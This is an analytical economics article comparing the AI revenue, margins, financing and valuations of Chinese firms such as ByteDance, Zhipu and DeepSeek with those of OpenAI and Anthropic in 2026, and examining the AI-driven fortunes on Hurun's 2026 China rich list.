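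You and Bye report that the two labs' combined revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The totals appear to add Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue, so they are lower than they would be under Anthropic's method and higher than under OpenAI's. But accounting can't explain growth this large. The combined run rate had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

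### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta

Large American technology companies probably earn a great deal from AI, but they rarely report it separately. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39 percent from a year earlier. Google Cloud grew by 103 percent. Ehsan attributes part of this demand to Anthropic, but Amazon doesn't say how much. Both clouds also sell ordinary storage, databases and computing, so their total revenue is far too broad a measure of AI income.

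Microsoft sells AI through its Azure cloud and Copilot, the assistant in its office software. It has sometimes given a single figure for both, such as the $13 billion AI run rate it announced in January 2025, up 175 percent in a year. Microsoft did not say how much came from each, and the figure is now too old to describe the business.

Adding the clouds to the labs would also count some money twice, since AWS's revenue includes what Anthropic pays it for computing.

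Investment also makes AI revenue harder to interpret. Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic, and some of the money they invest comes back to them as payments for computing. Ehsan points out that it is hard to know how much of this demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's second-quarter profit also included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion. This gain came mostly from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic, and none of it came from AI customers' payments. The rise in Anthropic's value also increased Anthropic's own reported loss.

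Google and Meta also earn money from AI indirectly, through advertising, but they don't report how much AI adds to their advertising sales. Meta told investors in July 2025 that, in tests, a newer advertising model had raised conversions, such as purchases after seeing an ad, by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook.

Meta, like ByteDance, can earn substantial sums from AI without selling it. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and if better AI raised its total revenue by 3 percent, that would add about $7 billion a year. This figure is only an illustration, with the same limits as the estimate for ByteDance's advertising.

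### The case against the American labs

Critics of the labs worry most that the labs owe more than their customers have committed to pay them. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over many years, while much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Herrera and Kahn. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion, by Parekh's estimate, and a smaller revenue run rate than Anthropic.

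The amounts due by 2030 come to about $106 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire October run rate. If computing continues to take about half of revenue, Anthropic needs average revenue of around $212 billion a year until then. It would reach that average by growing about 50 percent a year from October's level. It has grown far faster than that so far, including by 47 percent in the third quarter alone. But very few companies with $81 billion of revenue have ever grown by half every year for four years.

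Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The slowdown worried investors enough that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, briefed them on it in person, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

Competition probably explains part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that users disliked several of the Claude Opus models released before the autumn, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, so price cuts were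 a fairly small part of the slowdown. They could have a larger effect if rivals continue to cut prices.

Mowshowitz nevertheless considers Anthropic profitable and argues that it has spent very little money for a company of its size. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. He dismisses the huge net loss as a revaluation of notes that have already effectively become shares.

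He is right about the net loss, but calling Anthropic "profitable" is too generous. Anthropic attributes some of the positive cash flow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, which can reverse later. It also made an operating loss over the nine months as a whole and warns in its filing that it expects losses to continue. It is fairer to say that Anthropic can now roughly cover its current costs from revenue, which it was far from doing in 2025.

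Investors' money gives Anthropic time to adjust if growth disappoints. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. That would cover about two years of computing payments at the rate due over the next 12 months. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic then offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Most of its computing commitments fall after those two years, so this money does not settle whether Anthropic can meet them.

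Anthropic's third-quarter loss is also an argument for the commitments. The company lost money partly because it had too little computing under long-term contracts and had to buy more at short notice. Long-term contracts will lower its costs if demand keeps growing, but if demand stops growing, it will have to pay for computing it can't sell.

You and Bye describe two possibilities that could decide which of these happens. One is that coding agents caused a single burst of growth that will fade as most programmers adopt them, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. The other is that each major improvement in AI opens up a new kind of work, so growth picks up again before the last burst has ended. They think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many companies have yet to adopt existing AI. But Anthropic's commitments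 require several more years of fast growth.

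## Chinese and US AI income compared

ByteDance has announced an AI income run rate of $4 billion, and no other Chinese company has announced more. But the Global Times made its claim about China as a whole, so the comparison has to include other Chinese firms, which don't all count AI income the same way.

### The other Chinese firms

Alibaba gives two very different figures for its AI income. In May 2026 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said its AI model and application services had a run rate of more than 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), with a target of 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) by the end of the year. *“阿里AI的两种生意”到底怎么跑* (2026), a self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that Alibaba's "AI-related products" brought in 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter alone. The 8 billion yuan therefore probably covers only part of Alibaba Cloud's AI income, although 虎嗅 describes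 it as the total, including rented computing power. It is still a broader measure than token sales because it includes applications.

Both have grown since. The narrower run rate was probably the one that reached about $2.4 billion in August. Alibaba's AI-related products earned 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, or about $10.6 billion at an annual rate (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). By that measure Alibaba would be well ahead of ByteDance, but the total probably includes a lot of income from rented computing.

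The other large sellers of models are start-ups. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, which are popular with programmers. Moonshot makes Kimi, and MiniMax sells both language and video models. All of them grew so quickly in 2026 that figures from early summer were out of date by September:

| Firm | Earlier run rate | Later run rate | What the later figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over $1.2 billion, May | $2.4 billion, August | Models and probably AI applications |
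| Zhipu | $1 billion, July | $1.8 billion, early September | The whole company |
| Moonshot | over $300 million, June | over $1 billion, August | Mostly subscriptions and model access |
| DeepSeek | $400–500 million, July | $1 billion, September | Almost entirely model access |
| MiniMax | $300–430 million, April to May | over $800 million, August | One week's revenue times 52 |

*报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (36Kr, 2026) first reported Zhipu's $1 billion. At a September meeting with analysts, Zhipu gave the newer figure and raised its year-end target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. The target refers to annualized orders, which can differ from the revenue in the company's accounts, according to *智谱分析师交流会* (李佳, 2026). Moonshot's rise followed the release of its Kimi K3 model in July. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) reports that Moonshot is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. DeepSeek's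 figure comes from two people who spoke to The Information for *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

Some of these run rates are based on short periods. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026) reports that MiniMax's managers conceded their $800 million run rate was based on a single week in August. Zhipu's August run rate was $1.6 billion based on the whole month, but more than $2 billion based on the last week. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) adds that neither company has made clear whether its "ARR" is recurring revenue or a run rate.

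Their actual revenue was much smaller. Zhipu took in 954 million yuan ($140 million) in the first half of 2026, most of it from its API business, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). MiniMax took in $117 million over the same six months. DeepSeek earned about $71 million in seven months, as The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). These three totals add up to about a fiftieth of Anthropic's first-half revenue. The firms' combined run rate in the summer was about a twentieth of Anthropic's, so the Chinese labs look considerably closer by run rate than by revenue.

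Tencent and Baidu are harder to compare. Tencent's gains from AI appear mostly in its advertising revenue, according to *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. The American research firm Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, has the most useful estimate of China's total. It covers ByteDance, Alibaba, the four start-ups and Kuaishou, which owns the video model Kling, but not Tencent or Baidu. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) gives the seven firms' combined run rate as $10.7 billion, from figures dated between March and August.

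### The gap in the summer of 2026

ByteDance's $4 billion is a July figure. OpenAI's run rate was more than $40 billion in late August, and Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. ByteDance was earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI, a sixteenth as much as Anthropic and a twenty-sixth as much as the two combined. The seven Chinese firms together earned about a tenth as much as the two American labs.

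Excluding the cloud partners' share of Anthropic's sales hardly changes the comparison, since the two labs would still have earned 23 to 25 times as much as ByteDance. If Tencent and Baidu each earned as much from models as Alibaba, adding them would bring the Chinese total to $15.5 billion, and the two American labs would still earn almost seven times as much.

Some Chinese commentary made the gap look smaller. 虎嗅 put ByteDance's AI income at about a sixth of OpenAI's, using a mid-year run rate of $25 billion for OpenAI. A tenth is the better estimate, because the $25 billion figure must be from before mid-year. Otherwise OpenAI would have had to grow by at least 60 percent in about two months to pass $40 billion by late August.

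In July, Caixin reported ByteDance's claim that it earned more from models than all its Chinese rivals combined. The claim was plausible at the time but soon out of date. In August, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek had a combined run rate of at least $6.3 billion. This slightly supports the broader claim about China, because it shows that Chinese AI income doesn't depend only on ByteDance. But four of those five firms are start-ups without anything like Douyin's audience, so their success is poor evidence for Tian Feng's explanation, which depends on distribution.

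### Growth, profit and income per user

The claim that China leads looks stronger on growth. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) estimates that the main Chinese firms' run rate slightly more than tripled, from about $4 billion in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion in August. By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of 3.5 over roughly the same period. The growth rates were therefore similar, but the Chinese firms added $9 billion and the two American labs added $75 billion.

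A few Chinese labs grew faster than any American one. Zhipu's run rate rose from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, while Anthropic's took 15, according to 36Kr. Zhipu probably had an easier start, since by 2026 programmers were already used to paying for coding agents. Its speed is still impressive, because one investor had told 36Kr that the company would not reach $1 billion until the end of the year.

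On profit, the start-ups are far behind. Huxiu's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026) compares their first-half results with Anthropic's, and the gross margins below are Rhodium's estimates:

| | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Adjusted profit or loss | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | +$1.6 billion | about 65% |
| Zhipu | $0.14 billion | −$0.29 billion | about 26% |
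| MiniMax | $0.12 billion | −$0.29 billion | about 18% |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic's adjusted figure is an operating profit and the other two are net losses. Zhipu lost about $2 for each dollar of revenue and MiniMax about $2.50. Anthropic lost almost as much per dollar in 2025, so the Chinese labs could be at an earlier stage. But their thin margins make it harder for them to become profitable. Anthropic needs about $1.50 of sales to earn the gross profit that pays for a dollar of research, while Zhipu needs nearly $4 and MiniMax more than $5.

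DeepSeek is the exception, with a gross margin of 82.9 percent on model access in the first seven months of 2026. 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, describes this as higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but that compares one part of DeepSeek's business with the whole of the other companies'. Rhodium puts DeepSeek's overall margin in July at about 45 percent, which is probably lower because DeepSeek also pays to run a free chatbot without advertising. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on computing for paying customers, so its margin by the closest equivalent measure is around 85 percent. DeepSeek's margin on model access roughly matches that at much lower prices, which suggests that it runs its models very efficiently.

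Alibaba's cloud business is also profitable, with a margin of 14.5 percent before interest, tax and amortization in the September quarter. In the US, OpenAI forecasts that it will use $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited by Huxiu. ByteDance is in a much stronger financial position, with $20 billion of net profit in half a year, but that strength comes from advertising and shopping.

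The gap in income per user is also large. If all of ByteDance's $4 billion came from Doubao's 382 million monthly users, each would bring in about $10.50 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would need 3.8 billion users, nearly half the world's population, to match its current income. Both calculations include income from business customers, who provide most of ByteDance's AI income, so the gap in income per user between the two chatbots is probably wider.

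Douyin's advertising earns ByteDance an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day, according to *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账*. That is over a thousand times what Doubao was earning before it introduced paid plans.

### Paying for the investment

ByteDance can pay for much of its AI from profits, which is its clearest advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can do the same. Google is the closest match, since it has its own leading models and advertising income from search and YouTube. Even these companies now borrow heavily. Five large American cloud and internet firms raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025, Bianews reports.

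Other large Chinese firms have less spare cash than ByteDance. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan a year later. Alibaba's cash outflow grew again in the September quarter, when its capital spending was 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026).

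The Chinese start-ups, like OpenAI, depend on investors, but they have access to far less money. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan ($26 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter alone, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and they may be more willing to wait for returns. Investors in public markets are less patient. Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 in July and at HK$714 in September, so it had to issue more than twice as many to raise the same amount.

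Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese firms to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported that the income of China's AI labs covers less than 8 percent of that amount. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared the companies to someone running on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

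The American ratio is higher but still low. Rhodium estimates that data-centre investment in the United States will reach about $800 billion in 2026, and $105 billion is 13 percent of that. Data centres in both countries also earn money from other customers and improve existing businesses, so neither percentage measures the return on the investment. But the difference does not support the idea that China gets more income per dollar spent.

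### Why Chinese firms earn less

Low Chinese prices account for a large part of the gap. After recent increases, most leading Chinese models cost between 4 and 50 cents for a standard task, and the best few cost 50 cents to $1, according to estimates by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账*. The top Claude models cost $2 to $4, and the most expensive GPT models cost $1 to $2. A Chinese firm charging a quarter of Anthropic's price would have to sell four times as many tasks to earn the same amount.

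Chinese firms would have raised prices earlier if they could have done so without losing customers. DeepSeek raised its API prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 in August, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that customers had stayed. But DeepSeek's revenue run rate a little more than doubled over a few months, which is about what the smallest of those increases would have produced with no growth in use. Some customers may have used less or moved to a cheaper DeepSeek model, though the September run rate may also include some sales at the old prices. Still, doubling revenue without serving more traffic is an excellent result for a company that is short of computing power.

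Zhipu's experience is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Huxiu reports that its average API price rose by 101 percent in 2026 while token use grew more than fortyfold. Together, these increases would have multiplied revenue by about 80, but Zhipu's run rate grew only about 22-fold between January and August. The price and usage figures probably cover different products or periods. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan, for example, may pay much less per token than the listed price. Even so, customers clearly wanted more of Zhipu's models at higher prices.

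Wang Daiming, a Chinese writer on business software, attributes the income gap between Chinese and American labs more to their customers than to their models. In Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026), he argues that Chinese models can already replace the best foreign ones for many business tasks. American labs sell to software and financial companies, which earn high profits and can save a lot of expensive labour. Chinese labs sell mainly to manufacturers and wholesalers, which have thinner margins and gain less from AI, so suppliers compete on price.

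Wang's evidence is MiniMax. Its income from businesses rose by 703 percent in the first half of 2026, but its gross margin fell by 11.8 percentage points from the last quarter of 2025, to 17.9 percent. MiniMax is a weak example because it earns 60.8 percent of its revenue outside China, so Chinese manufacturers can't be the main reason for its low margin. A price war that extends to foreign customers fits the figures better.

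Other evidence supports Wang's broader point. Moonshot earns more abroad than at home, even though OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Chinese consumers are also much less likely than Americans to pay for AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap, open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI. If so, much of the benefit goes to the companies that use AI and never appears in an AI lab's revenue. China could gain a great deal from AI this way without having an edge in selling it.

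Chinese labs also lost sales because they were short of computing power. After demand rose in February, Zhipu limited its coding subscription to 500 new customers a day. When it lifted the limits in the summer, sales rose more than 15-fold. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 so it could serve existing ones. DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its computing power to train new models, which leaves less than 30 percent for running the ones it sells.

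American export controls on advanced chips are part of the reason, and in November Washington moved to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips in foreign data centres. But Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks that a shortage of money will probably matter more in the long run. Zhipu's case supports him, because after raising $5 billion in September the company said that computing power was no longer the main limit on its short-term growth. It expected the money to buy nearly 100,000 AI chips. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) also credits the financing with easing the company's shortage of computing power. Liang likewise said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models.

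China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) links the revenue gap to open-weight releases, which let anyone with enough computing power download and run a model. The developer earns nothing from that use unless its licence requires payment. When foreign demand for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 jumped in June, Zhipu could serve only about 10 percent of the traffic, and other companies hosting the open model served most of the rest.

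Zhipu would not have earned all of that money by keeping the model closed, because it didn't have the computing power to serve those customers. ByteDance, the largest Chinese seller, keeps most of its models closed and still earns only a tenth as much as OpenAI. Open releases probably explain a good part of the gap for Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but little of it for ByteDance.

Some developers have started to charge the companies that host their models. Zhipu now requires cloud companies with more than $10 billion of revenue to get a licence for its most advanced models. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from anyone who earns more than $20 million in 12 months from hosting Kimi K3, and has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30 percent of their revenue from the model. If Zhipu had received 30 percent of the revenue from the GLM-5.2 traffic that others served in June,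 at the same prices, its income from foreign demand for the model would have nearly quadrupled.

Access to foreign markets is the hardest cause to measure. Huxiu estimates that Chinese AI firms earn more than $2 billion a year abroad, about a sixth of their total. Doubling that would still leave them far behind US firms. Cost was already a barrier in 2025. *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (The Star, 2025) quoted an analyst who said that winning customers worldwide took much more capital, which Chinese start-ups had more trouble raising. Distrust probably adds to the cost. An American company that won't send its data to a Chinese server can run an open Chinese model on an American one, but then most of the money goes to the American host.

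### Could the gap narrow?

硅基君, who made Huxiu's growth estimate, sees the price rises and foreign sales as signs of real demand. In earlier years, Chinese AI companies mostly won customers by cutting prices. Chinese companies are also strong in video. Seedance brings in a large share of ByteDance's AI income, and Goldman Sachs expects Kuaishou's Kling to reach a run rate of $1 billion by the end of 2026. But video prices have started to fall, at least for Seedance.

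熵野, who wrote Huxiu's article on run rates, is more doubtful. He points out that API customers can use several models at once and move their traffic whenever a better or cheaper one appears. Anthropic's customers can do the same, but its higher margin gives it more room to cut prices.

If Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all reach their own targets for the end of 2026, they will have a combined run rate of about $10.4 billion. With Kling at $1 billion, DeepSeek unchanged and ByteDance at twice its July level, the Chinese total would be about $20 billion. That is between a sixth and a seventh of the $131 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI had already reached by October.

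The gap could also narrow because American labs lose business. OpenAI and Anthropic get 80 percent of their business income from the top 1 percent of customers, and some companies have reportedly switched to cheaper open models, according to *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账*. China would collect only a small part of that lost revenue. Suppose a company that spends $100 on Claude switches to a Chinese model on an American cloud at a quarter of the price. Anthropic loses $100, the cloud company takes in $25, and the Chinese developer gets $7.50 of that if it has negotiated a 30 percent share.

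## Chinese fortunes in the 2026 AI boom

Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones, but in 2026 they made many of their founders very rich. On 27 October, six weeks after the Global Times article, Hurun published its 2026 rich list for China, using prices from 1 September. It found that 1,529 people had at least 5 billion yuan (about $750 million) and that their combined wealth had grown 7 percent in a year to 32 trillion yuan, according to Hurun's release in 新浪财经's *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (2026).

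The fortunes of 785 people grew, including 263 newcomers. Another 911 people got poorer or stayed level, and 167 of them dropped off the list. These are some of the main winners and losers:

| Person | Main business | Wealth, billion yuan | Change in a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang Yiming (1st) | ByteDance | 670 | +43% |
| Zhong Shanshan (2nd) | Nongfu Spring, bottled water | 410 | −23% |
| Ma Huateng (4th) | Tencent | 346 | −26% |
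| Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei (6th) | Hengli, chemicals and ships | 302 | +59% |
| Liang Wenfeng (7th) | DeepSeek, AI models | 280 | new |
| Chen Tianshi (10th) | Cambricon, AI chips | 205 | +14% |
| Zhu Yiming (39th) | GigaDevice and ChangXin, memory chips | 109 | +808% |
| Wang Xingxing | Unitree, robots | 69.5 | new |

Hoogewerf, Hurun's chairman, called this "a two-speed economy", in which AI, chips and robotics surged while consumer goods, property and traditional manufacturing shrank. Associated Press' *China's rich list topped by $100 billion TikTok AI fortune* (2026) reports that, for the first time, no mainland property developer is in the top 100.

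The division is less clear than he suggests. Hengli's owners made the second-largest gain on the list, 112 billion yuan, mostly from building oil tankers. Ma Huateng, who founded and runs Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, lost 119 billion yuan, a quarter of his wealth and almost as much as Zhong Shanshan lost. 证券时报's *胡润百富榜：张一鸣登顶中国首富，梁文锋新晋第七* (2026) attributes Ma's loss to lower share valuations in Hong Kong and describes Tencent's games, advertising and financial services as sound. His wealth fell even though Tencent has a bigger audience in China than ByteDance and uses AI to improve its advertising, which is close to the strategy that Tian Feng praised.

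Hurun's explanation of Zhong's 120 billion yuan loss is also incomplete. Hurun attributes the loss to a fall in the shares of Wantai, a pharmaceutical company he also owns, but Nongfu Spring's shares probably fell too. About 80 percent of his wealth is in Nongfu Spring, so everything else he owns is worth only about 82 billion yuan. For Wantai alone to account for the loss, his stake in it would have had to lose about 60 percent of its value or more.

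Lei Jun of Xiaomi lost the most, with his fortune halving to $25.1 billion. A year earlier he had made the largest gain on the list, 196 billion yuan, which China Daily credited to Xiaomi's phone and electric car businesses.

### Zhang's fortune in dollars

News outlets give different dollar values for Zhang's 670 billion yuan. The Global Times report on the list, *AI fuels Chinese tech executives’ climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026), gives $94 billion. EconoTimes gives $99.7 billion, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) gives $100.5 billion.

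The dollar figures all start from the same number of yuan but use different exchange rates, of about 7.13, 6.72 and 6.67 yuan to the dollar. The 6.67 rate was probably current, because Yicai Global used it to convert share prices that same week. The 6.72 rate is probably from September, when the Global Times used it. The 7.13 rate looks about a year out of date, since China Daily was using roughly 7.10 in October 2025. The best figure is therefore about $100 billion.

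The stronger yuan makes Chinese gains look larger in dollars. Zhang's fortune, which was 470 billion yuan (about $66 billion) a year earlier, grew by 43 percent in yuan but by about half in dollars. Hurun measures changes in yuan, according to EconoTimes, so currency movements do not affect its growth figures. They do affect its count of dollar billionaires, which rose by 155 to 1,176, because the threshold fell from about 7.1 billion yuan a year ago to 6.7 billion now.

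### Where the gains came from

The ten people who gained most account for 56 percent of the list's total increase of 2.1 trillion yuan, and Hurun attributes most of their gains to AI and chips. The 56 percent figure overstates how concentrated the gains were, because the total increase is net of losses. Hurun also counts a newcomer's whole fortune as a gain. Liang accounts for almost a quarter of the top ten's increase, although he already had some wealth in 2025.

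Product sales explain the chipmakers' gains best. Cambricon (寒武纪) designs AI chips and is often called China's Nvidia. Its unaudited third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), shows revenue of 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for the first nine months of 2026, up 107 percent, and net profit of 3.7 billion yuan, up 131 percent.

Yet Chen Tianshi's wealth grew by only 14 percent, because investors had already bid up Cambricon's shares in expectation of much of this growth. His wealth had risen fivefold to 180 billion yuan on the 2025 list. Fortune (2025) estimated it at $24.1 billion that October, after Cambricon reported a 14-fold increase in quarterly revenue.

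ChangXin's sales are much larger. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and Hurun describes a sharp rise in memory prices over the summer. In October ChangXin expected a profit of more than 130 billion yuan (about $19.5 billion) for the first nine months, according to a 第一财经 headline that appears beside the article *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). ByteDance earned about as much in half a year. ChangXin profits from the AI boom without selling AI, a kind of AI income that the Global Times analysts hardly discussed.

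ChangXin's profit only partly explains why Zhu Yiming's wealth rose from about 12 billion to 109 billion yuan. The company was still unlisted when Hurun compiled its 2025 list, and its market value has since reached as much as 4 trillion yuan, more than the 3.3 trillion at which Hurun valued ByteDance. Some of his fortune could be temporary, because memory prices are known to fall as fast as they rise.

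Wang Xingxing's fortune depended more on the stock market than on Unitree's sales. Unitree listed in August, and on its first day of trading its market value briefly reached 440 billion yuan and Wang's fortune passed 130 billion. By 1 September his fortune had fallen to 69.5 billion. Unitree's business can't have changed nearly that much in a few weeks. If Hurun had used share prices from the peak, Wang would have been among the 40 or so richest people in China.

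Several founders of AI model companies also owe their places to share prices. Zhipu's Liu Debing and Tang Jie have 39.5 billion and 27.5 billion yuan, and MiniMax's Yan Junjie has 22.5 billion. Both companies are listed in Hong Kong and still make heavy losses. The two Zhipu founders' combined 67 billion yuan is about 70 times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026.

The fortunes of Liang and of Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, whom Hurun ranks as the richest self-made person under 35, depend on how private investors value their companies. Zhang's fortune does too, although ByteDance has far more revenue behind its valuation.

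State support is the hardest cause to measure. The Associated Press reports in general terms that government support helped some Chinese industries, including AI and electric cars, thrive. Cambricon's accounts show little direct help. It received 123 million yuan in one-off government grants over the nine months, about 3 percent of its net profit, though this excludes any regular grants tied to its normal business.

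Indirect help probably matters far more. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) attributes the company's results to strong demand in China for homegrown chips, and American export controls keep the best foreign chips out. Other Chinese chipmakers also grew. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) reports that Hygon's revenue rose by 58 percent over the nine months and that MetaX expected its own to at least double. Rapid growth at all three companies suggests that they benefited from a shortage as well as from their own products.

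Chip fortunes are not straightforward evidence of an edge in AI income, because much of Cambricon's revenue is money that companies such as ByteDance and Zhipu have to spend before they can sell anything. If a shortage of foreign chips pushes up the price of domestic ones, Cambricon's Chen Tianshi gets richer partly because Chinese AI companies pay more for chips.

### Monetization or fundraising

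Liang's fortune is hard to reconcile with Tian's view that monetization now matters more than fundraising. Hurun left Liang off its 2025 list, mainly because he had spoken of "no commercialization". Hoogewerf says that DeepSeek's valuation has since risen quickly to more than $50 billion, and he still describes Liang as having reached the top ten before fully commercializing.

Liang's 280 billion yuan is about $42 billion. That is 84 to 105 times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in July, which was $400 million to $500 million. Annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September, which lowers the multiple to 42. His fortune was almost 600 times the roughly $71 million that DeepSeek had taken in by the end of July.

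Like Bloomberg, Hurun usually values a private company based on its profit, using listed companies for comparison. That method doesn't work well for a business with little or no profit, so Hurun probably relied on the price investors had agreed to pay for DeepSeek. A price 10 percent lower would have reduced Liang's fortune by about $4 billion, eight to ten times the July run rate.

A founder's wealth also depends on how much of the company he owns, so it is fairer to compare the value of each company with its revenue:

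| Company | Valuation | Revenue at an annual rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ByteDance | $495 billion, September | $240 billion, first half | 2 |
| Anthropic | $965 billion, May | $65 billion, July | 15 |
| Cambricon | $88 billion, October | $1.9 billion, first nine months | 46 |
| DeepSeek | over $50 billion, September | $1 billion, September | over 50 |

The differences are very large, even though the dates don't match exactly and Anthropic's ratio would be higher using its revenue in May. Investors pay the least per dollar of revenue for ByteDance, Tian's example and the company with the most revenue, and the most for DeepSeek, which had barely begun to earn money. This is reasonable if they expect DeepSeek to grow much faster, but then they are paying for revenue it hasn't earned yet.

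Tian could answer that DeepSeek became so valuable only once it started to charge seriously for its models. Its fast revenue growth over the summer gives this some support. But if "monetization" includes income that investors hope for several years from now, it is not much different from success at fundraising, because investors in a funding round are betting on that income.

Cambricon is a better example for Tian, since its sales and profits doubled and it is profitable after research costs. Even so, Chen's wealth depends mainly on what investors expect. 郑 reports that Cambricon's shares fell 37.1 percent between their high at the end of June and 23 October, the day the company announced record quarterly profit. After that fall, the company was still worth about 118 times its yearly profit, projected from the first nine months.

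Cambricon has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over the three years to 2028. It is on course for about 13 billion in 2026, so it would need to average more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028.

Cambricon's stock of chips and materials grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September, according to 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*. That is more than its total sales over those nine months. This buildup is also why the company's operations brought in only 228 million yuan of cash while it reported 3.7 billion of profit. Stockpiling is sensible for a company that may have trouble getting chips made, but Cambricon will lose money on any chips it can't sell before better ones appear.

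### The same reasoning applied to American fortunes

If large AI fortunes showed which country leads in making money from AI, the United States would have a much stronger claim than China. In September, Bloomberg estimated the fortune of Google co-founder Larry Page at $293 billion and that of computer maker Michael Dell at $262 billion, according to Burleigh's article on Zhang. Dell had gained about $122 billion in a year, more than Zhang's entire fortune.

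Page and Dell together had $555 billion, while the ten richest people or families on Hurun's China list together had at most about $520 billion. Those ten include people who made their money from water, batteries and ships.

AI sales also contributed to Dell's gain. His company's quarterly revenue from AI servers rose 757 percent in a year, to $16.1 billion. Page's case is more like Zhang's. Burleigh links part of Page's gain to the release of Google's Gemini 3 model, but Google earned most of its money from search advertising long before that. This reason for discounting Zhang's fortune would also apply to Page's.

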